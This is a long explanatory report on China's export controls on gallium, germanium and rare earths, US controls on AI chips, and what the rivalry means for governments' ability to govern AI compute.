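# China's export restrictions on rare earths, gallium and germanium, and what they mean for controls on AI chips

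## What China and the United States each control, and why it matters for AI safety

An export control bars companies from shipping certain goods abroad without their government's permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. China began responding in 2023 with controls on gallium and germanium, and later added rare earths. Chipmakers, carmakers and arms makers need small quantities of these metals and buy them mostly from Chinese refineries. China has also opened legal cases against US chip companies. The two governments suspended some of these measures at Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025, and their truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

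Each country holds a chokepoint, meaning a stage of a supply chain that one country or a few firms dominate and that buyers cannot quickly replace. China's minerals serve as a counter-chokepoint, which a country uses to respond to another's chokepoint. This matters for AI safety because many proposals for limiting dangerous AI systems depend on someone having the power to decide who gets AI chips.

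### Gallium, germanium and the rare earths

Gallium is a by-product of processing ores mined for other metals. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter in the annual mineral statistics of the US Geological Survey (USGS). Refiners dissolve bauxite in a caustic solution to extract alumina, the powder from which smelters make aluminium, and most of the gallium dissolves too. A refinery with a capture unit can then recover it. The Atlantic Council's *Solving the US military's gallium dilemma requires turning trash into treasure* notes that China installed such units and the United States did not.

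China had the alumina because it had subsidised aluminium. *The Need to De-Risk Gallium Material Supply Chains*, in Microwave Journal, reports that China's aluminium output rose from 4.2 million to 40.2 million tonnes between 2000 and 2022. From the late 2000s, the state pushed large producers to install gallium recovery equipment because China's young LED and display industries needed the metal. In 2025 Chinese plants made about 900,000 kilograms of primary gallium, which Schnebele puts at 99% of the world total. Japan and Russia together made about 9,000 kilograms. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had stopped production between 2013 and 2016. A new producer would compete with Chinese plants that have enough idle capacity to raise their output by three-quarters, and it would be entering a small market. All the gallium metal that the United States imported in 2025 cost about $15 million.

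Germanium is a by-product of zinc and, to a lesser extent, coal. It earns zinc smelters so little that they have little reason to invest in recovering it rather than in producing more zinc, according to S&P Global's *Market Report* (2026). The United States has germanium-bearing ore, but an Alaskan mine sends part of its concentrate to Canada for processing (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). China's share of germanium is less certain than its share of gallium. Tolcin calls China the leading producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output. *From Mine to Microchip*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts China's share of production at 68%, while S&P Global puts its share of refining capacity at more than 90%. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because one measures output and the other capacity.

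The rare earths are seventeen metallic elements. They are fairly plentiful, but deposits worth mining are uncommon, and the elements are so alike chemically that separating them is the hard part. After miners crush and concentrate the ore, a separation plant splits it into individual oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, the metals into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and China's share of production grows at each step towards them. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* puts that share at 60% of mining for the magnet elements in 2024, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. In 2005 China made only about half of the world's magnets. For all the rare earths together, the figures in USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) imply that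 China did 69% of the mining in 2025, excluding anything it mined beyond its official quota.

US mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, more than those of any country but China, so ore is not the obstacle. Yet the United States imports all its compounds and metals of the "heavy" rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium and is hardest to obtain outside China. Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that all US imports of terbium and lutetium from 2021 to 2024 came from China. Johnston (2026) also reports in *Yttrium* that the country had no fully commercial plant for separating yttrium, a related metal.

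Cost explains much of this. The IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals estimates that a refining project costs from 20% to more than 150% more to build outside the dominant supplier country, and about 50% more to run. Only one company outside China sells the machinery for one important step in magnet-making, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Chinese policy explains the rest. From the 1990s China built up quotas, licences and taxes for the industry and undercut foreign producers by flooding the market, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025). It then used cheap materials to win the next stage of manufacturing. *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, calculates that importers generally buy more Chinese mineral inside wafers, magnets and batteries than as raw or refined material. Customs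 figures for the metals alone therefore understate the dependence. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia have slightly lowered China's share of rare-earth refining since 2023, making rare earths an exception among the minerals the IEA follows.

### Where a cut-off would bite

An AI processor is mostly silicon, so a cut-off of these metals would affect it indirectly. The most direct link is the network between processors. Training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly, much of it as light through glass fibre. Manufacturers add germanium to the fibre's core to keep the light inside, and Tolcin lists fibre optics first among US uses of the metal. The lasers and detectors at either end of the fibre need compound semiconductors, which are crystals that combine two or more elements. Gallium arsenide is one of the most common. Another,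 gallium nitride, wastes little energy at high voltage, so it suits power supplies as well as radar. Schnebele lists high-performance computers among the users of gallium-based circuits, along with defence and telecommunications. Some substitutes exist, such as indium phosphide for certain infrared lasers.

Rare earths are used earlier, in the chip factory. Motors with rare-earth magnets move wafers precisely inside chipmaking tools. Magnets also shape the plasma used in sputtering, where ions knock atoms off a slab of very pure material, called the target, and the atoms settle on the wafer as a thin film. Some targets also contain rare earths. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of the chambers where machines etch circuits. In the data centre, hard disk drives need a rare-earth magnet to swing the reading arm, but solid-state drives do not.

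Most rare-earth magnets go into products unrelated to AI, such as car motors, wind turbines, industrial machinery and weapons. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and critic of US chip controls, writes that all US missile guidance systems contain them. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he attributes much of the present trouble to those chip controls. The IEA estimates that China's widest set of rare-earth controls, now suspended, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk if fully enforced. Cars make up over $3 trillion of that. Data centres are also exposed, but they are well down the list of sectors.

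This leverage comes mainly from China's ability to cut off supply, rather than to raise prices. The IEA calculates that a car would cost only 0.1% more if rare-earth prices tripled. But carmakers can't keep their assembly lines running without magnets, and some temporarily halted production when Chinese exports fell in the spring of 2025. Data centres already in operation would keep running through a cut-off. AI companies would probably be affected later, through delays to network equipment, drives and spare parts for chip factories. Carmakers and arms makers are therefore likely to press the US government hardest to settle with China, and it could offer concessions on chip controls as part of a settlement.

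### How the American controls work

The United States is strongest at the other end of the supply chain, in the design of AI chips, the tools that make them, and the software engineers use to lay out circuits. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas explains that the Chinese technology company Huawei could build a phone operating system on open-source foundations after it lost access to Android, but must develop chip-design software almost from scratch, reproducing decades of industrial know-how.

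The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it restricted the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. For processors, it set the threshold at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations of manufacturing. Triolo points out that leading factories had by then moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, redesigned its products to fall just under the limits, and BIS moved the limits a year later. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more equipment, software tools and advanced memory chips.

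The basic tool is the licence, which an exporter of a controlled item must request from BIS. BIS may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse, and for some goods it announces in advance that it will refuse by default. A general licence covers many shipments over a period, so the exporter doesn't have to apply for each one. Besides its list of controlled goods, BIS keeps a list of buyers called the Entity List, and anyone sending controlled US goods to a company on it needs a licence. BIS has added more than a thousand Chinese firms since 2022, by Triolo's count. In September 2025 it extended the listing to any company at least half owned by listed firms, a change known as the Affiliates Rule, but it suspended the rule in November.

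Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make most of the world's advanced chips, so these instruments would be weak if they stopped at the US border. Two further rules extend US jurisdiction abroad. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25% by value. A Malaysian firm that builds a $100,000 server with $30,000 worth of controlled US parts needs a US licence to sell it to China, but would normally not need one if those parts were worth $20,000. The foreign direct product rule reaches further, because it can cover a product with no American content if the maker used American technology, software or tools specified in the rule. Hardly any advanced factory works without American equipment, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer can fall under US law. BIS applied the rule first to Huawei,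 then to Russia, and then to AI chips for China.

### The Chinese counterpart

China adopted an Export Control Law in October 2020. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which issues the country's export controls, had published a draft in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment's paper describes two of the law's articles. Article 44 allows enforcement against people and organisations outside China. Article 48 allows countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests "by abusing export control measures", a phrase aimed at the United States.

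The law stayed vague until the State Council issued regulations on dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The regulations took effect on 1 December 2024 and merged several older lists into one of about 700 items, by the count in USGS's *China*. Article 49, the key provision, lets MOFCOM extend its licensing rules to foreign companies that pass on specified Chinese items, sell foreign-made goods containing such items, or sell foreign-made goods produced with specified Chinese technology. The second power corresponds to the American de minimis rule and the third to the foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM made its broadest use of these powers in October 2025, when it claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths.

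Triolo argues that American controls forced China to get serious about building its own export control system. The dates only partly support this. China's export control law came two years before the American chip controls of October 2022, and the mining policy behind it goes back to the 1980s. But China began regularly using export controls against other countries' civilian industries after the chip controls, in 2023. Before that, it had mostly punished trading partners by blocking their goods without saying so, as with Norwegian salmon and Philippine bananas.

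China may struggle to police foreign factories, even though it has the legal powers to do so. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment doubted in early 2025 that it could soon match the American enforcement network. Rhodium Group's analysts found that MOFCOM lacked qualified staff abroad to check who ends up using Chinese materials, but that Beijing was working on it. In February 2026 MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese firms and restricted what companies in other countries could sell to them.

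### Weaponised interdependence

This is usually called weaponised interdependence, a term the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. They argued that global networks of trade, finance and data distribute power unevenly because traffic gathers at a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they called the panopticon effect, after the prison whose inmates a single guard can observe. It can also shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect.

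They also predicted that targets would respond by leaving the network, reducing their exposure or building their own hubs. In October 2025, Farrell judged that this had happened, with China "very deliberately copying the US". Both governments have also sought information from companies. In 2021 US officials asked chip manufacturers, including Taiwan's TSMC, to share data on stocks and deliveries "voluntarily", and indicated that they would compel those that declined. China's licensing process for rare earths now asks foreign companies for detailed business information too, and they resist for the same reasons. Farrell expected the offices that run China's controls to survive even if Beijing withdrew particular rules. He was less sure that Beijing would use them well, because it has had little practice and the United States often misjudged the consequences of its own measures.

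### What AI safety researchers want from control over compute

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. Researchers who worry that powerful AI could cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, are interested in compute because it is physical. A government can count chips, track their sale and find the buildings that house them, which it cannot do with an algorithm. The large number of chips involved also makes them easier to track. Harithas estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processors, and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

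Control over compute could serve four tasks. The first two, denial and stopping, both depend on the chokepoint effect. Denial means keeping a company or state from assembling enough chips to build a dangerous system. Stopping means halting work already under way, for instance by cutting off new chips, spare parts or rented computing, or by switching machines off. The United States attempts denial today, and how well this has worked is disputed. Harithas argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory, and he thought it probably could for some years. Stopping is harder, because refusing a licence does not affect chips that a buyer already has.

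Monitoring means knowing who has large amounts of compute, where it is and roughly what they are doing with it. Verifying an agreement is narrower and more demanding. If two governments promise not to train systems above a certain size, each needs evidence of the other's conduct that does not depend on the other's word. Unlike denying a rival chips, verifying an agreement is hardly possible without the rival's consent. The panopticon effect is the useful one here, but information that shows a rival is keeping an agreement can also show where it is vulnerable. Harithas expected China to conceal its computing strength, perhaps by placing large clusters at sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would not stand out.

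The rules, records and devices that serve these purposes can be called safety infrastructure. The United States built its chip controls to stay ahead of China rather than for these purposes, and China now has controls of its own. It is unclear whether controls built for rivalry can do the four tasks if the rival can retaliate. They could fail through fragility, which means they stop working when a supply or a partner is lost. A shortage of gallium for network lasers would be an example. They could also fail through bargaining dependence, which means a rule's survival depends on what its owner is offered, or threatened with, in unrelated talks. For example, the United States could give up a chip rule so that its carmakers can get magnets, even if no chip factory had lost any supplies.

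## Gallium and germanium: licences in 2023, a ban in 2024

On 3 July 2023, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. Three days earlier, the Dutch government had published licensing rules for some of the machines made by ASML, the world's leading maker of chipmaking lithography equipment. The United States had introduced its own controls on chipmaking tools nine months before. China's rule applied to every destination and covered eight gallium and six germanium products, according to *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*, an article on Mining.com. Exporters had to submit the contract and state the final user and the purpose. China chose two metals that the US government had put on its list of critical minerals in 2022, as a briefing from USITC, the US trade commission, noted.

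The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), summarises the official case for the licences: both metals clearly have military as well as civilian uses, other countries control such goods too, and China was protecting its security and meeting its international obligations. MOFCOM did not present the licences as a response to anyone. *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the American think tank CSIS, read them largely as a warning shot, meant to show China's hold over sensitive US supply chains without doing wide damage. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, thought that Chinese officials also used licence applications to learn how much metal leaves the country and which industries depend on it, which would be a small-scale example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

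China still exported no gallium metal in August or September 2023, then 250 kilograms in October and 1,530 kilograms in November, according to customs data published by the Shanghai metals-information firm SMM in *National Export of Forged and Unforged Gallium in November* (2023). *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar et al., 2024) estimates China's net gallium exports in 2022, before the controls, at 159 tonnes, or about 13 tonnes a month, although that figure may include compounds and wafers that the customs data for the metal leave out. Foreign buyers had stockpiled, and the Carnegie researchers found no severe disruption in US industry.

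MOFCOM was issuing licences by October, as the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets noted in *China grants gallium, germanium export licences*, but it issued them slowly. Early in 2024 traders told Fastmarkets that approval generally took more than a month after the parties signed a contract, and that they could not tell what standard officials applied. One Chinese trader thought the process had tightened again after November, even for Japan and South Korea, and had heard of few new companies getting a licence. The price of germanium dioxide inside China diverged from the price elsewhere, so Fastmarkets started a separate Rotterdam price for buyers outside the country, as it explained in *Launch of germanium dioxide, in-whs China, yuan/kg price assessment*.

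### Announcement No. 46

BIS issued its package on chipmaking tools and memory chips on 2 December 2024. The US Commerce Department said it wanted to keep China from making advanced chips for weapons and for AI with military uses. MOFCOM published Announcement No. 46 the next day, with immediate effect.

The announcement is only a few sentences long in the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024). Its first clause prohibits exports of any dual-use item to US military users or for military uses. Under the second, MOFCOM would "in principle" not permit exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and it would check the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly. Antimony is used in ammunition and night-vision equipment, and the superhard materials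 include synthetic diamond. The words "in principle" left MOFCOM room to approve a sale without amending the rule.

A further sentence made any organisation or person, in any country, legally responsible for passing Chinese-made items to a US buyer in breach of the two clauses. Thomson Reuters observed that no earlier Chinese export regulation had banned re-export so broadly. MOFCOM could attempt this because the new dual-use regulations, which included powers over conduct abroad, had taken effect two days earlier. But the ban on re-export applied to goods that originated in China, and it did not plainly cover a wafer that a Japanese firm had grown from Chinese gallium.

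MOFCOM justified the ban on grounds of national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, and its text does not mention chips. Kurtenbach's *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials* (Associated Press, 2024) reported the ban as a reply to the American package. The ban came one day after that package, which makes any other reading hard to defend. Both governments justified their measures by the military uses of the goods, but the measures fell mostly on civilian buyers.

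Prices barely moved. *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*, published by Fastmarkets, put gallium in Rotterdam at $470 to $550 a kilogram on 6 December, unchanged since 8 November. Germanium was at $2,900 to $3,000, and only the lower end of that range had risen, by $50. A European trader told the agency that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing". But some holders of gallium stopped offering it for sale while they waited to see how MOFCOM would enforce the rule, and prices are not very informative when hardly anyone is selling. Four months later, US manufacturers reported "acute" shortages, particularly of germanium, in an industry survey that S&P Global cited. The US government held a reserve of germanium but none of gallium.

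### One metal, several prices

By 2026 the price of either metal depended mainly on which side of the Chinese border it was on. Argus Media, in *Argus Non-Ferrous Markets* (2026), assessed them at three points on the route from the refinery to the foreign buyer. These are its figures for 12 May, in dollars per kilogram, with the prices inside China converted from yuan:

| | At the Chinese plant | At a Chinese port | Delivered to a European airport |
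|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, 99.99% pure | about 310–325 | 550–600 | 2,300–2,500 |
| Germanium metal, 99.999% pure | about 2,200–3,000 | 3,225–3,250 | 10,300–11,000 |

The price difference of about $1,800 a kilogram between a Chinese port and a European airport reflects scarcity, since freight can't explain it. Anyone who holds gallium outside China, or has permission to export it, can charge several times what it cost. By May 2026, European prices had risen more than fourfold for gallium and more than threefold for germanium from the Rotterdam prices of December 2024. Later that month, a gallium exporter gave a similar figure for the purest grades, above $2,300 a kilogram, in SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026). In September Guancha, relaying a Reuters report, put prices outside China at nine to ten times their level when the controls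 began.

Besides the controls, Reuters pointed to rising demand from AI, fibre-optic networks and infrared imaging as a cause of the higher prices. Inside China, where no export licence is needed, gallium and germanium both rose 26% between early January and early May 2026. Some of that rise came from speculation. The electronic exchange Zhonglianjin launched new contracts in the two metals on 8 May, and both rose 10% on the first day. Traders told Argus Media that individual investors did most of the buying while the big producers stayed away. One of the traders added that gallium capacity was still growing and that infrared demand for germanium was weak. The 26% rise is small compared with the gap between Chinese and European prices, which opened after licensing began.

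The export figures are harder to interpret because the totals are so small that a few shipments can change a month's result. Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Nov 2025* recorded gallium exports of 15,570 kilograms in October 2025. That was more than China's monthly average for 2022, even though the ban on US sales was in force. December's exports were 130% higher than in December 2024, the month the ban began, according to Asian Metal's January 2026 report. Its April 2026 report shows that exports fell 17% from January to February.

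China's quarrel with Japan over Taiwan and security partly explains this. China stopped shipping both metals to Japan early in 2026. Gallium shipments resumed in May (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*), and Japan took all 6,000 kilograms that China exported that month. No gallium metal went directly to the United States or Europe, although China had suspended its ban on US sales six months earlier.

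Germanium shipments to Japan were still on hold in June. China exported 3,581 kilograms of germanium metal worldwide in the first half of 2026, 29% less than a year earlier, according to JRJ's *中国上半年金属锗出口3581千克，同比减29%，6月增546%* (2026), a machine-written summary of customs data. Exports in June were 620 kilograms, more than six times as much as in June 2025, but only because that month's total was below 100 kilograms. On the broader measure used by Nassar and colleagues, China's net exports of germanium averaged almost 3,000 kilograms a month in 2022.

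S&P Global expected that by the end of 2026 producers outside China could supply about 20 tonnes of gallium, leaving a gap of 678 tonnes, and would fall 177 tonnes short on germanium. Foreign users would have to fill those gaps from China, recycled metal or their own stocks, so the gaps measure dependence rather than unmet demand. Most buyers seem to have coped. *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) reports that chipmakers in the United States and Britain were still getting enough critical minerals in September 2026, but with more paperwork and at higher prices.

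### The Geological Survey's model of a complete halt

Nassar and colleagues at the USGS estimated what the United States would lose if China stopped all exports of gallium and germanium for a year. They used data for 2021 and 2022, before any of the controls, and built their model in two stages.

The first stage is the market for the metal. They divided the world into China and everyone else, took away China's exports, allowed for stocks that could fill part of the hole, and calculated the price at which the remaining supply would meet demand. The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how far buyers and producers respond to price. For gallium they estimated an elasticity of demand of −0.53, so that a price rise of 10% cuts purchases by about 5%, and an elasticity of supply of 0.40, so that the same rise brings out about 4% more metal. Let *r* be the new price divided by the old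 one, and *s* the supply lost, after stocks, as a share of what the rest of the world was using. Then

*s* = *r*^0.40 − *r*^(−0.53)

The first term is the amount producers would offer at the new price if no supply had been cut off, and the second is the amount buyers would still take, each relative to its old level. For a complete halt of gallium exports, Nassar and colleagues found that the price would rise to a little over 2.5 times its old level, which makes the two terms about 1.46 and 0.60. The rest of the world therefore loses supply equal to 86% of its former use. Plants outside China replace 46 percentage points of that, and users go without the other 40.

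The estimated effects for germanium were much milder, with a 26% price rise and a 5.5% fall in quantity. Canada, Belgium and Russia also produce germanium, and the researchers judged that stocks alone could offset a cut of up to 58% in China's exports.

The second stage estimates how the shortage affects the wider economy. It uses an input-output table, which records how much each of 405 US industries buys from every other. A computer searches for a new pattern of production that uses no more gallium than is available and exceeds no industry's capacity. It picks the pattern closest to the old one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in sales between industries, sales to final buyers and value added. The idea is that firms hit by a sudden shortage try to carry on as before.

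A table like this treats everything an industry makes as the same product, which would be a serious error here because most chips contain no gallium. Nassar and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each industry's output uses the metal and assumed that this part would shrink first. If a tenth of an industry's output needs gallium, the industry no longer needs the metal once its output has fallen by a tenth. Any further fall in output comes from problems at its customers or suppliers.

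On this basis, a year without Chinese gallium would reduce US GDP by $3.1 billion, or about 0.013%, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. The loss would be $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both together. The combined figure is slightly below the sum because both losses fall on the same industries.

This loss is a tiny share of GDP, but it is about two hundred times the $15 million that US buyers paid for imported gallium metal in 2025. Higher metal prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss. Nearly all the rest comes from goods that firms cannot make. A chipmaker without gallium arsenide loses the whole value of the amplifier it would have built, and the firm that mounts the amplifier on a circuit board loses sales in turn. The semiconductor industry bears 46.5% of the loss, and the rest is spread thinly across many other industries, including circuit-board assembly,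 vehicle electronics and computers. Users have few ways to avoid these losses in the short run. Jessica DeGroote Nelson of Edmund Optics, a US lens maker, told Reuters that germanium has no one-for-one substitute and that changing the material means redesigning the product.

The estimate covers the metals, their compounds and wafers, but not finished devices that foreign factories might fail to deliver because they too were short of the metals. It treats all forms of a metal as interchangeable, although a plant that makes ordinary gallium can't necessarily make the very pure grades that chips need. It also assumes that customers can't switch to alternatives, such as from fibre to wireless links. And GDP is a poor measure of harm to the armed forces, since a radar that arrives two years late barely affects GDP.

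The model's price estimates look far too low against events since 2023, though the comparison is rough. Prices outside China rose nine- or tenfold, even though China never stopped exports for a full year. The model estimated that prices would rise 2.5-fold for gallium and 26% for germanium. Growing demand explains some of the difference, since the model holds demand fixed and looks only one year ahead. Its assumption about spare capacity also looks doubtful. Nassar and colleagues counted idle gallium plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, while warning that these might not be available immediately. By 2025, high prices had not brought those long-closed plants back into production on any significant scale.

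The higher price does not justify a proportional increase in the GDP estimate. With the model's elasticity, a price nine or ten times higher would mean that users outside China had cut their gallium use by about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Pao's account of chipmakers who could still get enough. More likely, the quoted European price comes from a spot market where a few buyers in a hurry compete for a few kilograms, while most users rely on contracts, stocks or wafers from China. The $3.1 billion estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude for a complete halt, which has not happened.

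### A ban aimed at one buyer

The model also assumes that the United States would lose the same share of its supply as every other country outside China. Announcement No. 46 instead shut out only the United States and let other countries apply for licences as before, which gave US buyers a reason to look elsewhere.

They could do so in more than one way. The simplest is a swap, in which US firms buy metal from other producers and those producers' former customers buy from China instead. This breaks no rule, and the ban only changes who buys from whom. A swap can work for germanium, because about a third of the supply comes from outside China, but it can hardly work for gallium, where the share is about 1%. Gallium must reach the United States inside a product, such as a wafer or a finished component from a country that still has Chinese metal, or through a trader who buys it in a third country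 and breaks the resale clause by sending it on.

The Carnegie Endowment's researchers judged early in 2025 that buyers had probably got round the controls through re-export and transshipment. Chinese authorities have tried to stop the practice, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, but gallium shipments are so small that illicit ones are hard to spot. The 6 tonnes that China exported in May 2026 would fill about one cubic metre. At that month's prices, a trader who moved a kilogram from a Chinese plant to Europe could make around $2,000 before costs.

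How much metal took this route is uncertain. Chinese customs data record only the first destination, and a reseller who wants to hide where the metal came from will declare another origin on arrival. The totals are consistent with the Carnegie researchers' view but don't prove it. Officially, all 15.6 tonnes that left China in October 2025 went to countries other than the United States. Some of it could have been shipped onward, but industry in those countries could equally have used it all. US manufacturers reported shortages in April 2025, which suggests that metal arriving through third countries did not fully replace direct sales, at least for germanium.

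Such leaks limit what a ban of this kind can do. As long as other countries receive plenty of metal, US buyers can obtain some of it by paying a premium. To make the ban effective, China has to restrict sales to everyone, which harms countries with which it has no dispute over chips. Prices followed this pattern. They hardly changed when MOFCOM banned sales to the US in December 2024, but they rose in Europe, which the ban did not cover, as licensed supply grew scarce. CSIS concluded from the price surge and the trade data that little Chinese gallium was reaching world markets.

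MOFCOM can also single out a buyer without a ban by leaving its applications unanswered. AXT, a US company that makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe. Although MOFCOM had suspended the ban in the middle of that quarter, AXT had still received no permits for gallium arsenide bound for the United States, because its customers there counted as "dual use" buyers.

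This makes the ban less effective as a means of pressure but convenient to bargain with. Beijing could offer to suspend it as a visible concession while keeping the licensing system, which restricted exports more than the ban did. A US negotiator who gave up part of a chip control in return would have to count approved permits to know what the United States had gained.

### Suspended until 27 January 2027

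MOFCOM suspended the second clause of Announcement No. 46 shortly after the Busan truce. Announcement No. 72 of 2025 set the suspension to run from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026, according to ChemRadar, a database of chemical regulation. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that MOFCOM extended it by two months, to 27 January 2027, three days before it was due to end. The extension also keeps the stricter checks on graphite on hold.

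The first clause, on US military users and military uses, has stayed in force throughout, as Global Times noted in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The 2023 licence requirement has also stayed in force. Since MOFCOM suspended only the second clause, the sentence on resale presumably still binds a foreign trader who supplies a US arms maker. This matters a good deal for gallium, because the same compound semiconductors are used in radar and telephone networks, and a supplier may sell for both uses.

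Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended a pause in its US-specific restrictions but kept its export-control regime in place. She also noted that the suspension's new end date comes soon after the truce ends on 10 January. The day after MOFCOM's announcement, Washington set out plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including one of 20% on Chinese goods. If the two governments fail to agree and MOFCOM does nothing, the ban on sales to the United States will automatically return on 28 January.

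## Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025

On 4 April 2025, MOFCOM began requiring licences for exports of samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium to any country. China's gallium ban of December 2024 had applied only to US buyers. MOFCOM's spokesperson cited national security and non-proliferation, as in the earlier cases, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025).

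The licences were more likely a response to US tariffs than to chip controls. Two days earlier, President Trump had announced new duties on imports from most of the world, and within weeks the United States and China had raised their duties on each other's goods to 145% and 125%. The Diplomat's *China's Export Control Playbook* places the licences in this escalation, along with those for tungsten, indium and three other minerals in February. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, instead presents the April licences as retaliation for US chip controls. The dates fit tariffs better, because China had already responded to the chip package of December 2024 within a day, and the US government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 chip until 9 April, five days after MOFCOM acted.

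### What exporters had to file

CIRS Group's *China Imposes Export Controls on Certain Medium-to-Heavy Rare-Earth-Related Items* gives Announcement No. 18 in English. The announcement requires export licences for each element as metal, alloy, oxide and compound, for the sputtering targets used in chipmaking, and for two kinds of magnet. Samarium-cobalt magnets keep their strength at the temperatures found in jet engines and missiles. Neodymium magnets, the usual kind in electric motors, are covered if they contain terbium or dysprosium, which manufacturers add to help them withstand heat. The announcement sets no minimum content, so a magnet with even a trace of dysprosium needs a licence, according to *China's rare earth exports slump in May as magnet sales curbed*.

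The Chinese exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies to MOFCOM for the licence, with the same kinds of documents as for gallium. China's dual-use regulations give MOFCOM 45 working days to decide once it has accepted an application. A firm that applied on the first working day after the announcement could therefore have waited until about mid-June for a decision within the deadline. Because the rule took effect immediately, some interruption to exports was inevitable, like the two months without gallium exports in 2023.

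Customs checks caused a second delay. Exporters must declare whether their goods are controlled, and customs officers may hold a shipment while they question the declaration. All rare-earth magnets share one customs code, whether or not they contain dysprosium or terbium, so officers also held up magnets that needed no licence. SMM (2025) gave this as the main reason exports fell so far in May.

Approvals were slow in the first two months. CLEPA, the European car-parts association, said in early June that companies had filed hundreds of applications and that China had approved about a quarter. MOFCOM said on 7 June that it had approved "a certain number" and would approve more.

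### Magnets and factories

China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, the least in any month since February 2020, according to GDN Online. That was 74% less than a year earlier and 53% less than in April, when exports had already halved from March. The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025) reported that total rare-earth exports still rose 23% from April to May. The total was a poor measure of the shortage because it included many products that the controls did not cover.

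US buyers lost a larger share of their magnet supply than most other customers. They received 46 tonnes in May, less than a tenth of what they had bought in an ordinary month the year before. Slow paperwork can explain much of the worldwide fall, but not the larger US drop. MOFCOM may have processed US applications last. US firms may also have bought more of the magnets that needed licences, and the customs totals can't separate the two effects.

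Carmakers felt the shortage first. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan from late May. Several European car-parts plants shut down in early June. The Standard reported that European semiconductor firms were warning they were weeks from stopping too. Exports recovered before many of these warnings could be tested.

Yttrium stayed scarce for longer. By November 2025 yttrium oxide, which is used to coat etching chambers, cost many times more in Europe than in China. Aerospace companies and chipmakers warned of shortages, but no chip factory is known to have closed for lack of it. The damage that drew politicians' attention in 2025 was in car plants, roughly as the IEA's ranking of exposed industries would suggest.

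### Geneva and London

In mid-May, US and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. US officials expected magnet exports to resume. But MOFCOM had never described the licence requirement as a measure against the United States, and it kept the requirement in place. Magnet exports in May were the lowest of the year.

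The US government responded with controls of its own. On 23 May BIS sent letters to two makers of chip-design software, Cadence of the US and Siemens of Germany, saying that they now needed licences to sell the software to China. Synopsys, the third large supplier, received its letter on 29 May. Such letters bind only the recipient, so BIS can impose a control within days without publishing a rule. BIS also restricted jet-engine parts and some chemicals. Design software was an obvious choice because China would take years to replace it, as Harithas had argued.

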